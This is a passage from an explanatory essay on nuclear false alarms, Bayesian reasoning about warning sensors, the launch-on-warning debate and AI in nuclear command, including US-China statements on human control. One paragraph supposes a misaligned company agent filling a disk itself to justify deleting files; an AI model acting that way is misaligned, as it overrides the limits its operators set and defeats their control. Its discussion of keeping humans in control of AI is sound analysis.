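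The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of its line checks, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The Air Force had set up a separate test site after the 1979 alarm, at a cost of $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have dealt with a real attack while they were still looking for the source of the bad data.

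During a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983, one officer's judgement mattered more than the rule. Early-warning satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, but the signals came from sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles and that he didn't trust the new system. He made his judgement before ground radars could check the warning, because any missiles would still have been beyond their horizon. The radars later detected nothing.

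Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and nobody knows whether his superiors would have waited for radar confirmation if he had reported an attack. The public account also relies heavily on interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed, whereas declassified memos document the American alarms.

### How much do two alarms prove?

Even a good sensor gives mostly false alarms when attacks are extremely rare. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one quiet hour in a thousand. In a billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990, and about a million false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

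990 / (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1%.

Now add a second sensor with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first. Both would detect about 980 of the attacks, and both would give a false alarm in about 1,000 quiet hours. The probability of an attack after two alarms is

980 / (980 + 1,000) ≈ 49.5%.

The second alarm makes an attack about 500 times more likely, but a president who launched at that point would still have about an even chance of attacking a country that had done nothing.

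The result also depends heavily on whether the sensors' false alarms are independent. The table shows what happens if a false alarm in one sensor makes a false alarm in the other more likely, for example because both signals pass through the same computer.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Probability of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 49.5% |
| 1% | 8.9% |
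| 10% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

If the second sensor repeats one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, the probability of an attack is still below 10% when both sound an alarm. If it repeats all of them, its alarm provides no further evidence of an attack.

Disagreement between the sensors is more informative. If the first gives an alarm and the second detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about one in 100,000. The situation in 1979 and 1980 was similar, except that neither kind of sensor had detected anything. But the lack of a detection is evidence against an attack only if the sensor is working and covers the right area. Under the instruction that Hayes describes, commanders could rate a sensor system's coverage "green" with up to a quarter of the threat area uncovered.

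The chance of an attack before any alarm sounds matters as much as the sensors do. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, a single alarm brings it to about 50%, and two independent alarms bring it to 99.9%. The sensors are the same as before, so this confidence depends on someone's guess about the enemy's intentions. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been much more dangerous if they had happened at a time of high tension or coincided with Soviet missile tests.

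Such a coincidence was quite possible. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one initially appeared to be heading for the United States. Satellites and radars can both correctly detect a launch like that, so their agreement is good evidence that a missile is in the air but not that anyone is attacking.

### The dispute over launching on warning

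Launching on warning means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land, based on sensor data alone. Defenders of this option point out that missiles in silos are fixed targets, so an enemy that expected to destroy them and the command posts on the ground might be tempted to strike first. The ability to launch in time removes that temptation. Hart and Goldwater's description of the warning system supports part of this argument, because submarine missiles could destroy much of the system soon after it first detected an attack.

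Critics reply that the same ability makes a false alarm far more dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that technical faults and human errors are common enough that a combination may eventually persuade leaders to launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners made launching under attack part of US war plans. Before that, the plans had put more weight on confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Critics also argue that the United States can wait to respond because its submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate.

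The two sides even disagree about what US policy is. A commentary on the defense news site Warrior Maven responds to warnings by former defense secretary William Perry. It cites Bob Bell, a White House official who said in 1999 that the United States had never had a launch-on-warning strategy. Bell's statement is compatible with Blair's account, since war plans can include an option that no president intends to use. But having the option still puts pressure on a president who has a few minutes to decide whether to use it.

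The threshold inequality helps to show what the dispute is about. Let p be the probability that the alarm is false, L the loss from launching on a false alarm, and W the loss from waiting during a real attack. If launching has no other benefit, it is better than waiting only when

**p < W / (W + L).**

Suppose L is 1,000. If W is also 1,000, the threshold is 0.5, and two independent alarms narrowly fail to meet it because they leave p at 0.505. If surviving submarines reduce W to 10, the threshold falls to about 0.01, so the president should wait unless the attack is about 99% certain.

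Defenders could object that W should include deterrence, because a known policy of waiting might invite an attack. That is a good reason to evaluate the whole policy and not just the moment of decision. But deterrence depends on what the enemy expects before an attack, and launching in response to a false alarm doesn't deter anyone. If the enemy already expects the submarines to retaliate, being able to launch from silos within minutes adds less deterrence, while the risk of launching on a false alarm stays the same. The critics have the better argument as long as submarines can survive and receive orders.

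### Making it cheaper to wait

Most ways to reduce W have to be in place before an alarm. Submarines need to be at sea already, and someone with authority needs to survive to send them orders, which is one purpose of airborne command posts. Bombers also reduce W, because they can take off to escape an attack and return if the alarm is false.

Strategic Air Command let a duty officer order crews to start their engines on a single ambiguous warning, but only the president could order a nuclear attack. Starting the engines was easy to reverse, and Hart and Goldwater call it a prudent step. A low threshold for protecting the forces made it possible to keep a much higher one for launching missiles.

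Even these steps were risky, because Soviet officers might detect them. When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a US defence official couldn't rule it out. Crews can't undo the other side's response by turning their engines off again.

The Soviet Union took a more drastic step to make waiting less risky. Its Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, was meant to ensure retaliation even if a US strike killed the political leaders. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Leaders who trusted Perimeter had less reason to launch early. But the system also created a new way for a mistake to start a war, and Blair was uneasy about giving so few people this power in a system with so much automation.

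Waiting also has option value, because a president can decide later with more evidence. US satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so waiting until the first warheads should have landed provides a third kind of evidence. With the same invented error rates, the probability of an attack given three independent alarms would be 99.9%. That evidence arrives too late for a president who thinks the missiles in silos must be launched before the warheads land, but a president who can rely on submarines can wait for it.

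A company can prepare for its agent's emergencies in the same way. If it keeps spare disk space for the order system, the agent can wait until morning for permission to delete the logs. This is safer than letting the agent delete files on its own whenever the disk is nearly full, because a misaligned agent could fill the disk itself.

### AI and human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was a political statement, not a treaty, and it didn't define human control or provide a way to verify compliance.

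In September 2026, the two countries also agreed in writing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Such a channel might have been useful in 1979, when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev learned of the false alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

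After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in an interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By contrast, both governments had announced the September measures in written statements.

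Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but it is less clear and sets a weaker requirement, that humans be involved rather than in control. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as speaking of "any" military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an agreement about major decisions, and notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

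AI could give leaders more time to decide. The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* describes US efforts to connect sensors in space, on land and at sea so that officers get a single picture of an attack sooner. If software combined the data in seconds instead of minutes, the president could use the time saved to decide. The software could also compare the sensors continuously and point out contradictions like those of 1979 and 1980.

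However, combining the data could weaken the two-sensor rule. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, sees this risk in China, where there is interest in merging data from different types of sensor and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. If officers see only the AI's overall estimate, they cannot tell when the radars disagree with the satellites. A mistake by the AI would then affect both sources, as in the bottom row of the table on dependence.

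Developers would also have trouble training and testing such a system because there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so they would have to rely heavily on simulated ones. The data that reached NORAD's displays in November 1979 showed a simulated attack, and an AI trained on similar simulations might have been more likely than the officers were to treat it as real.

Faster analysis may not lead to slower decisions either. If AI helped one country find another's submarines, waiting would become riskier for the second country, which would then have a stronger case for launching on warning. Commanders might also use the time saved to plan a faster response instead of checking the warning again. A president with three minutes to approve a confident recommendation from an AI would be involved in the decision, as Bessent's formula requires, but might add very little to it.

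Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who would respond to it. The same separation would make sense for AI. A system that assesses warnings should not also recommend whether to launch, and officers should still be able to see what each sensor has detected without going through the AI.
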